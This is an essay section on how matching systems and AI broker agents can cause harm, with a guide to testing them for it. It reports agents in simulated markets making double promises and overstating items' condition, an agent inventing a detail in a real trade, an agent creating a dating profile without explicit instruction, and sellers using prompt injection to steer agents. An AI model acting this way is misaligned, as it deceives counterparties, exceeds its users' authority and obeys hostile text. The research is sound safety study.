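| The pair | Risk score of 0.81 | A 16-year-old passenger at night | A report from the woman to whom Hinge recommended him again |
| A repeat pattern | None in the trial reports | Three complaints in 15 days | Reports from several women by early 2023 |

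The base-rate problem is a good defence for Uber, which had a statistical estimate about Dean's trip, but a poor one for Hinge, which had a direct accusation against Matthews. Suppose Hinge believed that only one such report in ten was accurate, and that a man who had raped one date would attack one in ten of the others. The chance that an accused man's next date would end in an assault would then be 1 in 100, which is 2,500 times the risk of a flagged trip in the earlier example.

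The Pennsylvania case is harder because none of the three complaints alleged an assault and Uber doubted at least one. Uber could still have stopped matching the driver with lone passengers at night while it checked the others. Match Group had stronger evidence against Matthews than Uber had against the driver, and it could reasonably have acted on weaker evidence than Uber needs, because a mistaken ban can cost a driver his income but only keeps a Hinge user off some dating apps.

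## AI agents as brokers: laboratory markets and first deployments

Hinge's software recommended Stephen Matthews, but each woman could look at his profile, write to him and decide whether to meet him. An AI agent acting as a broker can take over most of those steps and may close a deal before its user has seen any of the alternatives.

An agent needs a lot of information about its user to work well as a broker, and it can share that information with others. To hire a plumber, it might give out the user's address, budget and the hours when the house is empty. Most people would share these details only with the plumber they had chosen, but an agent that requests quotes from ten firms could send them to all ten.

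Speed also matters more, because an agent can read and accept an offer within seconds, before slower sellers have replied. Many users share the same model, so one quirk can affect millions of shoppers. Users see what the agent brings back but usually not what it turned down, so they may never learn that a better offer existed. Like the women who never saw the advertisement for science careers, these users and the sellers an agent passes over are poorly placed to complain.

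Most of the evidence on these concerns comes from simulated markets in which AI agents trade with each other.

### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built largely at Microsoft. Some agents act for customers and others for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches for restaurants, asks them about menus and amenities, receives priced offers and pays for one.

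A customer benefits only if the order meets every requirement:

**benefit = value of the order (zero if anything is missing) − price paid**

The researchers set the value of a correct order at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas usually cost $11, a correct order at that price is worth $22 to the customer and leaves her $11 better off. If the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating, she is $11 worse off.

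The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller open models. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones. When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best suited its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the best possible total. When the agents had to search on their own, the commercial models still did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores amenities.

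When searches returned 100 results instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent under GPT-4o, 44 percent under GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65 percent under Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses listed, however long the list was.

The models accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time under some conditions. Bansal and colleagues say that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was smaller in at least one of their own cases. GPT-4.1 chose contractors' first offers 60 percent of the time and their third offers 13 percent of the time, a difference of less than five times. A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, the leading commercial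 models chose each about equally often, regardless of their order in the list.

Taking the first offer doesn't hurt a customer if later offers are no better, so the percentages alone don't measure harm. The losses from longer lists are better evidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early acceptance contributed to those losses, because an agent that writes to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an early offer from one of them. They did not test this explanation separately.

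### How a fast seller beats a better one

Suppose 1,000 customers each need a repair worth $200 to them, and three equally skilled firms offer to do it. The customers' agents accept the first offer 80 percent of the time, the second 15 percent and the third 5 percent. These figures are invented but fall within the range that Bansal and colleagues found.

| Firm | Time to reply | Price | Gain per customer | Jobs won | Customers' total gain |
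|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | $150 | $50 | 800 | $40,000 |
| B | 10 seconds | $120 | $80 | 150 | $12,000 |
| C | 1 minute | $100 | $100 | 50 | $5,000 |

The customers gain $57,000 in total. They would have gained $100,000 if every agent had waited a minute instead of one second and chosen firm C.

Firm C has no reason to compete on price. If it cuts its price to $90, it still wins 50 jobs, and its revenue falls from $5,000 to $4,500. If it buys software that answers before firm A's, it can charge $150, win 800 jobs and take in $120,000. The other firms will then want faster software too.

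Suppose firm C takes a minute to reply because it checks its workers' complaint records before deciding whom to send to someone's home. The agents then send 95 percent of customers to firms that reply too quickly to have checked. A bias towards speed can therefore increase pair risk even though no agent prefers a dangerous worker.

### Do newer models still do this?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the *Magentic Marketplace* test on 2026 models, but several studies cover parts of it. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small open models picked the first hotel in the list 88 to 100 percent of the time, so whoever set the order largely determined their bookings. The other 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed this test, and nearly all responded to price.

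That is reassuring about choosing from a list, but the main problem for leading models was deciding whether to wait for another offer. An agent that sees all the hotels at once doesn't have to make that decision.

AI agents still seem to have trouble waiting for a better offer, and contacting more buyers doesn't help much if the agent then settles too early. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent sells an item to one of several buyers and tries to find the one who values it most. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, talked to 3.8 buyers on average but sold to the best one only 46.5 percent of the time. A model trained for the task talked to fewer buyers, 2.4 on average, but did better by waiting until the best buyer had raised their offer.

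The first offer can influence the price as well as the choice of partner. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that the first offer anchors later offers, including the opening offers of agents on the other side of the market, even though those agents were free to ignore it. A seller who replies first may therefore gain even if the buyer's agent then bargains with other sellers.

### Millions of shoppers with the same habits

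If shoppers have different habits, their mistakes partly cancel out. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when one model does the shopping. They built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to each choose one for a typical person.

Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two models, including GPT-4.1, chose it about 25 percent of the time. If a million people delegated this purchase, moving them all from GPT-4.1 to Sonnet 4 would shift about 200,000 sales to that watch, even though the watches hadn't changed. The agents never picked some brands of stapler.

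A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents chose it, and the effect differed between models. For Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selection fivefold, from 4.5 percent. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Gemini the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted towards products in the top row.

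The agents also made plain mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. A user would find this mistake hard to spot because they would still receive the product they wanted.

Kireyev's newer results suggest that models differ in their preferences as much as in their habits. Given the same hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, booked rooms averaging $393. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 would pay almost five times as much as the largest for an extra point in a hotel's review score. Someone whose assistant switches to a model that is cheaper to run could end up in more expensive hotels.

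These experiments involved products, which aren't burdened by popularity as people can be. If agents that share a model also agreed on which dating profiles are most attractive, they would all write to the same few people and worsen the crowding described earlier. None of these studies has tested that.

### Persuading the agent

A seller who knows how agents choose can tailor its descriptions to them. Bansal and colleagues tested five kinds of manipulation in business descriptions: fake awards, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors, and two forms of prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model. The stronger injection contained a false warning that health inspectors had closed a rival restaurant and an instruction not to contact it.

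| Model | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually unaffected |
| GPT-4.1 | Largely resistant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Largely resistant, but the stronger injection had some effect among restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Injection often redirected all payments to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B (small open models) | As for GPT-4o, and fake awards and popularity also worked well |

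Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best of the models tested, but under some conditions it settled too early, accepting the first offer every time.

Ordinary marketing is harder to defend against because it may be true. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured its effect in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that takes a 10 percent premium, the sentence has the same effect as a 10 percent discount.

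At equal prices, six of the tested sentences and framings won at least 95 percent of the time, which made them seem equally powerful. Measured as a price premium, their effects ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. For headphones that cost $100, the weakest was therefore worth $1.60 to the seller and the strongest $21.40. Most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. The result also doesn't prove that the models chose badly, since a product with 10,000 buyers may be better than one without them. The user pays the premium either way, and an agent that can't check the claim will pay it even when the claim is false.

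Sellers can use AI for this as well. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures from their mock shop and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three-quarters of the tests, the new text made no clear difference. In the rest it produced large gains, including a rise of 23.6 percentage points for an iPhone cover. *Toolflation* (2026) studies this contest with newer models. The buyers are coding agents, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that choose among software tools. The sellers are agents, running on five different models, that write the tools' descriptions. The study finds that sellers, without being told to, distort the market by tailoring their descriptions to the buyers.

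### One phone, two buyers

Some harms don't appear in any single conversation. For example, an agent can negotiate politely with two people and promise both the same phone. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market to catch failures like this. The software records what each agent owns and the condition of each item, so the researchers can check an agent's promises against those records.

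The researchers ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents. They then copied each market, gave the model under test control of 20 agents, and ran the copy for another week. They tested five models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each under ordinary instructions, under pressure from sales targets and deadlines, and under instructions to exploit other traders.

All five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions. Deadlines increased agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more double promises. Ordinary sales targets, which a user might set without bad intent, made the agents less reliable.

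| Instructions | Agreed sales that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition | Average earnings per agent per week |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.4% | $20 |
| Exploit other traders | 33.4% (GPT-5.4: 55.5%) | $33 |

Most of the additional earnings came from items the sellers had never held. The market recorded these sales as completed because both buyer and seller had confirmed them. A company that judged its agents by completed sales would see an improvement.

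The market's design causes part of the problem. The market does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so agents must keep track of their own promises. Wang and colleagues chose this design because people on real resale sites often make arrangements by message. A site that marked the phone as taken after the first acceptance would prevent many of the double promises, whichever model the seller used.

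*BazaarBench* also counts privacy leaks as safety failures. An agent fails if it gives out a phone number or address, or if it sends a photograph of an item without turning on privacy protection. A picture of a bicycle may show a house number or contain the GPS location where it was taken, and the buyer keeps that information even if the sale falls through. This is the clearest experimental counterpart to the plumber example, although the simulation uses fictional addresses and text descriptions in place of photographs.

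### Free negotiation against formal matching

If agents bargain badly, a market could instead let them submit rankings to a central procedure. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared the two approaches. Five agents looked for partners among five others, playing job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers gave every agent a ranking of the other side and repeated each combination of conditions 100 times.

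In free negotiation, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply to a partner at any point. In one version, the software paired them at random each round, and in the other, the job seekers, students or parents chose whom to approach. Under the five formal procedures, the same agents each submitted one ranked list, and fixed rules determined the matches.

The researchers counted how many matches were stable, in Gale and Shapley's sense, and how many were efficient, meaning that no applicant could get a better partner without another getting a worse one.

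| Procedure | How it assigns partners | Result with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Gale and Shapley's method of provisional offers | Stable in at least 86% of trials under every condition |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | The same, but it then removes claims that blocked others without helping the claimant | Efficient in roughly 60 to 100% of trials |
| Boston | Finalises as many first choices as possible, then second choices, and so on | Agents often misreported their rankings |
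| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants pick in random order | Efficient in at least 99% of trials |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants swap their priorities with each other | Usually efficient, but in under half of trials in some job markets |

Agents that were paired at random and negotiated freely reached stable matches in at most 60 percent of trials and efficient ones in at most 46 percent. Agents that chose whom to approach did better, and in a few settings they reached a stable match almost every time. But their success depended heavily on which rankings the researchers had given them, and a market operator wouldn't know in advance whether its users' preferences were easy to match.

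The AI agents submitted their true rankings more often than people did. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant can't gain by lying about their ranking, but many people don't realise this. In two of the test markets, the agents ranked truthfully 95 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for people in an earlier experiment. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, where lying can sometimes help an applicant, the figures were 87 percent for agents and about 70 percent for people.

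This honesty depended on the matching rules. Under the Boston procedure, where lying often helps, the agents frequently lied and often got a better partner as a result, sometimes at another agent's expense. The results also varied with how the researchers described the market. Matches were efficient 60 percent of the time when it was presented as a market for jobs and 67 percent when it was presented as one for schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was identical.

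Hoshino and colleagues gave every agent complete information about everyone's preferences, to make lying as easy as possible. That makes the honesty results more impressive, but it leaves out the difficulty of learning what a user wants. A formal procedure might also protect privacy, because an agent would give its ranking to the operator without having to discuss its user with every possible partner, but the experiment did not measure this. A stable match can still be dangerous, as with Clara and Karl.

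### Auctions that route tasks to agents

Agents also compete for work from users. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study a market in which each user's request goes to the highest-bidding agent. The winner pays its bid, answers the request and earns a reward based on the answer's quality. An agent that expects to answer well and cheaply can afford to bid more, so the request should go to a capable agent.

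The market can misroute requests because bidders offer less than a request is worth to them. Suppose a specialist values a request at $10 but bids $6 because it expects weak competition. A less capable agent values the request at $8, bids $7 and wins. The market then creates $8 of value instead of $10. In the worst case, this kind of misrouting reduces the value an auction produces to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what was possible.

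Competition raises that guarantee. If at least two bidders always value a request at half the average top value or more, the winning bid can't fall below that half. The auction secures it and at least 63 percent of the remainder:

**0.5 + 0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82**

Trivedi and colleagues then simulated the auction with 110 language models and more than 30,000 questions. The auction achieved 99.2 percent of the best possible value. Sending each broad type of question to the model that was best at that type achieved 89.4 percent, and sending every question to the single best model achieved 78.1 percent. The auction did better because each bidder could estimate its own chances on each question. It did less well when one strong model faced three weak ones, and in an unfavourable case it lost 5.1 percent of the value. Replacing one weak model with a second strong one reduced the loss to 0.8 percent.

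Value here means the chance of a correct answer minus the cost of producing it. Trivedi and colleagues explicitly leave out anything else the winner might gain, for example by placing an advertisement in its answer. This is the most important omission for safety. Suppose someone in debt asks for advice. An honest agent expects to earn $1 from the answer and bids 90 cents. Another expects to earn $1.50, because it would also receive 50 cents for passing the user's details to a predatory lender, so it can bid $1.20 and win. The auction works as designed, yet it sends a vulnerable person to the agent with the most to gain from exploiting them. The simulation contained no such bidder, so its 99.2 percent result does not measure this risk.

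### Real goods, and deals nobody noticed were worse

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them on Slack without asking for approval. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

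Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the same market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

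The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to Opus about 17 percent of the time. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices, so people with the weaker model couldn't easily have compensated with better instructions.

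Nobody lost money to a better agent, because the employees carried out only the deals from the version that used Opus for everyone. The measured disadvantage comes from deals they never carried out. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. Strangers with a financial motive might exploit a weak agent much more.

The real exchange showed how little an agent may know about its user. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent arranged for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and made up the detail that it had just moved into a new place. This was harmless between colleagues, but on a dating or housing site, an invented detail like this would give the other person a false picture of whom they were about to meet.

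### Agents and matchmakers in use

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working after the user closes the app. On personal accounts, they were at first available only to subscribers paying at least $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to its cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists examples of what a Dot can do, including looking for a better internet deal, watching for apartments within a user's budget, and finding leads for a small business.

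Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that a Dot can start a refund request once the user agrees, and that US subscribers can let it buy things through Wallet, a feature that asks for approval. Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords, and Keverenge writes that they will soon have their own email addresses.

Approval protects users from purchases they don't want, but it does less to prevent poor choices. A user who approves an apartment viewing sees the apartment the Dot found, not those it skipped. Approving a payment also doesn't undo anything the agent has already told a landlord. The laboratory studies tested other systems, so it is unknown whether Dots favour the first reply or the top of a list.

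*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the expansion as a response to Meta's rival agent, Muse. If a million users asked either agent for a fitness watch, a shared quirk could shift sales as much as in the earlier example, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

Matchmakers such as Known have brought AI to dating, where a bad introduction can do more harm than an unneeded purchase. The best-known complaint so far concerns consent. In February 2026 AFP reported that a student's AI agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents act for people, and had begun screening matches without his explicit instruction. He was looking for a partner, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was. AFP also found a profile that used a model's photographs without her consent, which exposed her to approaches from strangers on a site she had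 never joined. A person may have told an agent to use the photographs, so this isn't clear evidence that an agent acted alone.

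## Testing a matching system for harm

A company can test a friend recommender, dispatch method or dating agent for harmful introductions before launching it, and should continue afterwards. The tests that put nobody at risk come first:

1. List the pairs the system must never make and the pairs that need watching.
2. Run the system on simulated users.
3. Probe it with test accounts.
4. Try it on some real users, in a trial that allows for interference.
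5. Ask the people it introduced what happened next.
6. Watch the whole network for months.

### Forbidden pairs and risky pairs

Software can check every proposed introduction against a list of forbidden pairs before a user sees it. This needs no statistics, because a single forbidden pair is a failure. A dating app's list should include any user and a person they have reported, because Hinge recommended Stephen Matthews to a woman who had already reported him. As another example, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, recommends in its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* that services with a high risk of grooming, and large ones with a medium risk, should by default not suggest children's accounts to anyone.

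Risky pairs, such as a new driver and a lone passenger leaving a bar, are allowed, but the system should count them. The company should decide before the test how large an increase in these pairs would stop the launch. Otherwise, staff who have spent a year on a popular feature will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

A list catches only the dangers that someone has thought of and that the software has the information to recognise. Facebook's staff probably wouldn't have thought to list matches between two patients of the same psychiatrist, and the profiles may not have identified them as patients. Ofcom's rule applies only where a service has some way of telling users' ages. A birth date that the user typed in is enough, so the rule doesn't protect a child who claims to be 30.

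### Simulated users and test accounts

Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market that shows how to test a matching system against known right answers. They generated each customer's needs and then a set of businesses, only some of which met all those needs. In the version with contractors, a customer may require a crew that has passed background checks. If the agent hires a crew that hasn't, the customer loses the price of the job, the same loss as when a crew lacks the multilingual staff a customer required. A safety test would also assign each pairing of crew and customer a probability of theft or assault.

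A ride-hailing company could run its simulated dispatch twice, giving the software the true risk of every pairing in the first run and only the information it would have in reality in the second. If incidents fall sharply in the first run and barely change in the second, the company needs better information about risk. If they barely change in either, the software may be giving risk too little weight against waiting time, or there may be too few safe drivers. But a simulation contains only the dangers its builders put in, so it can't show what happens when an adult lies about his age unless some of the simulated adults do.

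Test accounts can reveal failures in the real software, but finding none is weak evidence that the software is safe. Suppose a company records 3,000 independent suggestions made to test accounts and finds no forbidden pair. It can then be 95 percent confident that the rate for such accounts is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. On a service that makes 100 million suggestions a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would produce almost 100,000 forbidden pairs daily.

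Unlike outside auditors, the company can calculate what the new version would have suggested to its real users last week, without showing them the results, and count every forbidden and risky pair. This test includes real friendships and habits, but it can't show which suggestions people would have accepted.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per million introductions | Harmful introductions ÷ all introductions × 1,000,000 | A rise in the number of introductions |
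| Lift ratio | Rate of risky introductions in one group ÷ rate in a comparison group | High rates in both groups |
| Share of harmful contacts that began with a suggestion | Harmful contacts from suggestions ÷ all harmful contacts | How many harmless contacts began the same way |
| Concentration of exposure | Share of risky introductions that went to the most exposed 1 percent of users | The total number |
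| Outcomes for people never matched | Rate of harm or loss among those who sought a match and got none | People who had stopped looking |

Harm per million introductions can fall while total harm rises. If an app makes 100 million introductions and 50 per million end badly, that is 5,000 cases. If a new version makes 150 million introductions and 40 per million end badly, that is 6,000 cases.

The share that began with a suggestion becomes much more useful when the company also knows what share of all contacts began that way. If s is the share of harmful contacts and b the share of all contacts, then

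**risk of a suggested contact ÷ risk of any other contact = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]**

If the system suggested 80 percent of harmful contacts, as a Facebook employee estimated, and 50 percent of all contacts, then a suggested contact is 4 times as likely to be harmful as one it didn't suggest.

Measuring concentration matters because averages can hide it. Suppose two recommenders each make 10,000 risky introductions among a million teenagers. The first gives one risky introduction to each of 10,000 teenagers, while the second gives 100 to each of 100 teenagers. The second has probably learned something that singles those teenagers out, but neither the rate nor the lift ratio for teenagers would show this.

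The last measure prevents a company from improving its figures by turning people away, for example by refusing every late-night request from a bar.

### How many trips a trial needs

Suppose a ride-hailing company wants to know whether a new dispatch method reduces incidents by 10 percent. It chooses 80 percent power, so the trial would detect a real reduction of that size four times in five. It also chooses 5 percent significance, so if the method made no difference, chance would produce a significant result one time in twenty. The number of trips needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is

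**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

p₁ is the incident rate under the old method and p₂ is the rate under the new one. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. When incidents are rare and p₂ is 0.9 × p₁, the formula simplifies to about 1,490 ÷ p₁, so the trial has to continue until the old method has produced about 1,490 incidents and the new one about 1,341.

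With Uber's US figures for 2017 to 2022, when it averaged about 1.05 billion trips a year, the requirements are:

| What the trial counts | Rate | Trips in each arm | Time for both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most serious incidents | 1 in 5 million | 7.4 billion | 14 years |
| The five categories Uber publishes | 1 in 500,000 | 745 million | 17 months |
| All reports of assault and misconduct | 400,000 in 6.3 billion | 23 million | 16 days |

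Uber handles more than a billion trips a month worldwide, according to Nilles. At one billion a month, a trial that counted only the most serious incidents would need every Uber trip in the world for about 15 months. This calculation assumes that trips are independent. Randomising whole cities to prevent interference would require even more trips, because those in the same city share drivers, bars and weather.

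A company can shorten the trial by testing a stronger change. A trial needs only about 235 million trips in each arm to detect a method that halves the most serious incidents.

The company can also limit a trial to trips where the change should matter. In the earlier invented example, the riskiest 1 percent of trips held 20 percent of the most serious incidents, so halving the risk on those trips would reduce the total by 10 percent. A trial of all trips would still need 7.4 billion in each arm. A trial of only the trips flagged as riskiest would need about 12 million, which the company could collect from 1.2 billion trips of all kinds. This works only if the company flags trips the same way in both arms, before it chooses the driver. It also has to check that assigning safer drivers to flagged trips doesn't leave riskier drivers for everyone else.

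### Can lesser reports stand in for assaults?

Counting all reports makes the trial more than 300 times smaller, but about three-quarters of those reports concern things like flirting and remarks about appearance. When they are used to judge whether a change prevents rape, they serve as a surrogate outcome, a common event that stands in for the rare one that matters. Medical researchers do the same when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks.

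We have some reason to trust less serious reports as a surrogate for serious ones. Uber found that drivers with previous reports of sexual misconduct were much more likely to have further incidents, so the two kinds of report partly involve the same men. But that doesn't show that a change in dispatch will affect both kinds. Keeping talkative drivers away from lone passengers could reduce complaints about remarks without preventing assaults by a driver who says little and attacks passengers who have fallen asleep.

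The trial would not expose such a failure. With 23 million trips in each arm, the company should expect about five of the most serious incidents under the old method. If the new method doubled the rate, there would be about nine, and chance could easily explain the difference. The total number of reports would also barely change, because the most serious incidents make up only 0.3 percent of them.

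Nilles says Uber doesn't publish the less serious reports because they are more subjective, often less detailed and harder to categorise. Yet Uber's claim that its risk-scoring software reduced reports by 10 percent is based on reports of assault and misconduct together. Random assignment spreads vague and mistaken reports evenly across both groups, so a count that is too unreliable to publish as a total may still be useful for comparing them. But the combined count can't show that the most serious assaults also fell by 10 percent.

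Lesser reports are therefore a fair early warning and a good reason to stop a change that increases them. The five published categories are better for testing a claim about serious assault, and a company of Uber's size could collect enough reports in them in under two years. Uber could also check whether past dispatch changes that reduced lesser reports usually reduced reports in the published categories by a similar proportion. If so, lesser reports would be a more reliable surrogate.

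### Following people up

Fraud, stalking and assault often happen after two people have left the app, so the company has to ask users about these harms. It could survey a random sample from each arm at fixed times, such as a week, three months and a year after each introduction. These times need to be the same for everyone because pairs who met recently have had less time to come to harm.

Surveys also help with under-reporting. If only a fifth of victims report an incident, and the share is the same in both arms, comparing reports still gives the right percentage change. But the comparison is misleading if the new version changes the share of victims who report. Suppose harm stays the same, but that share falls from 20 to 18 percent, perhaps because the new version introduces more people who have friends in common and hesitate to accuse each other. Reports then fall by 10 percent, and the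 company wrongly concludes that harm has fallen.

Asking everyone the same questions avoids some of this, but it works only for fairly common harms. If 5 percent of people experience unwanted contact, detecting a 10 percent reduction requires about 28,000 answers in each group. The people harmed most may also have deleted the app or be unwilling to reply.

Wrong ages also distort the results. Suppose 6 percent of suggestions to children are risky, compared with 2 percent of those to adults, so the true lift ratio is 3. If one in ten accounts with an adult birth date belongs to a child, the recorded rate for adults is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 percent, and the lift ratio appears to be 2.5. The company could estimate the true ages of a sample of users and report the ratio using both the recorded and the estimated ages.

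Following up with people can also put them at risk. A message asking whether a date turned violent may appear on a phone while the attacker is holding it, so the company should let people choose how it contacts them and keep the first message neutral. The company also has to keep a record of whom it suggested to whom, and a leak of that record could repeat the original harm to the psychiatrist's patients. It could reduce this risk by keeping records only for a random sample, storing them separately from names, and deleting them after a fixed period. But researchers then couldn't return to old experiments with new questions, as LinkedIn's researchers did.

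Police or hospital records could reveal assaults that nobody reported to the app. An independent body could match those records with the trial's and give the company only the totals for each arm. But that body would still be handling very sensitive information about people who never agreed to it, and the method would miss victims who went to neither the police nor a hospital.

### Watching the network for months

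Some harms, such as a friend recommender gradually separating two communities, take longer to appear than any reasonable trial of individual users would last. To detect this, a company could keep the old version in some cities for a year and compare them with cities that have the new one. It could measure the share of new friendships that cross between groups, how concentrated suggestions are on a few people, and how many people leave because nobody contacts them. However, the cities may come to differ for other reasons, and the company may find the damage only once it is hard to reverse.

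A small pilot can also miss harm that appears at full scale. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulates a financial society of AI agents in which some manipulate the market. Larger societies collapsed at a lower percentage of harmful agents, although the number of harmful agents was higher. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that a society of 100 agents collapses when 10 percent are harmful, and a society of 1,000 when 4 percent are. A pilot with 100 agents, 5 of them harmful, would survive, but a full market of 1,000 with the same percentage would collapse.

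The same number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger society, so a company that kept the number fixed while expanding the test would get the opposite impression. The reach of the agents' network also affected the point of collapse. But each simulation lasted only 30 days and kept its connections fixed, so it can't show what happens when a recommender keeps adding new ones.

### What current safety tests cover

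Ofcom's draft code contains a testing measure that would suit matching systems. When certain services test a new version of a content recommender on live users, Ofcom recommends that they count the illegal items identified through complaints, how many times users saw each item and how many people saw it. It also recommends that they log the results and the version they chose. But the draft's definition of a content recommender excludes any system that "suggests users and groups to follow", and the harms that bring a service under the measure don't include grooming or fraud. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* objects that the final code doesn't always require the largest and riskiest companies to include product test results in their risk assessments.

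AI companies publish their own safety tests in system cards, which accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that draw on difficult real conversations to check whether the model's responses and actions break OpenAI's policies. The tests for users under 18 cover six categories (sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities), but none concerns the people a teenager meets.

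OpenAI's tests of agents come closer, because they grade what the model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI found Astra much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or take more access than it should. An agent could still do badly as a broker without breaking such limits, for example by contacting a dangerous landlord with its user's permission. Astra also resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23 percent. This largely blocks one way for a dishonest seller to influence an agent's choice, but in the market that Bansal and colleagues built, sellers could gain a large advantage just by replying first.

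Anthropic says it tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 on multi-agent orchestration, the coordination of several AI agents on one job, but agents that work well together may still contact the wrong people.

Researchers have gone further in testing many agents at once, mostly for honesty and privacy. In Wang and colleagues' simulated second-hand market, agents can report other users and arrange for a buyer and seller to meet. Its six kinds of failure are the double promises, missing items, overstated conditions and privacy leaks described earlier, plus premature confirmation and false claims about reputation. The buyer can inspect the item at a meeting, but none of the six covers danger to either person.

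Wang and colleagues also record the stage each failure reaches, from an agent considering it, to another trader acting on it, to the failure running its course. A dating app could likewise record when its software proposes a forbidden pair, when a user sees the suggestion, when the two start talking and when one reports harm. The early stages would happen more often than the harm itself, so the app could learn from far fewer introductions.

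*AgentSocialBench* (2026) tests privacy in more than 300 scenarios where agents coordinate on people's behalf. The eight models tested were under the strongest pressure to leak information when they coordinated across different areas of a user's life. Instructions meant to protect privacy could backfire, as models given approved wording for private matters sometimes revealed more partial information. For example, an agent might tell a stranger that its user has "a health matter" on Thursday. *Got a Secret?* (2026) finds that tests of a single exchange systematically underestimate privacy risk once agents operate in a community. It recommends varying who is connected to whom and how long they interact, which a test of introductions would have to do anyway.

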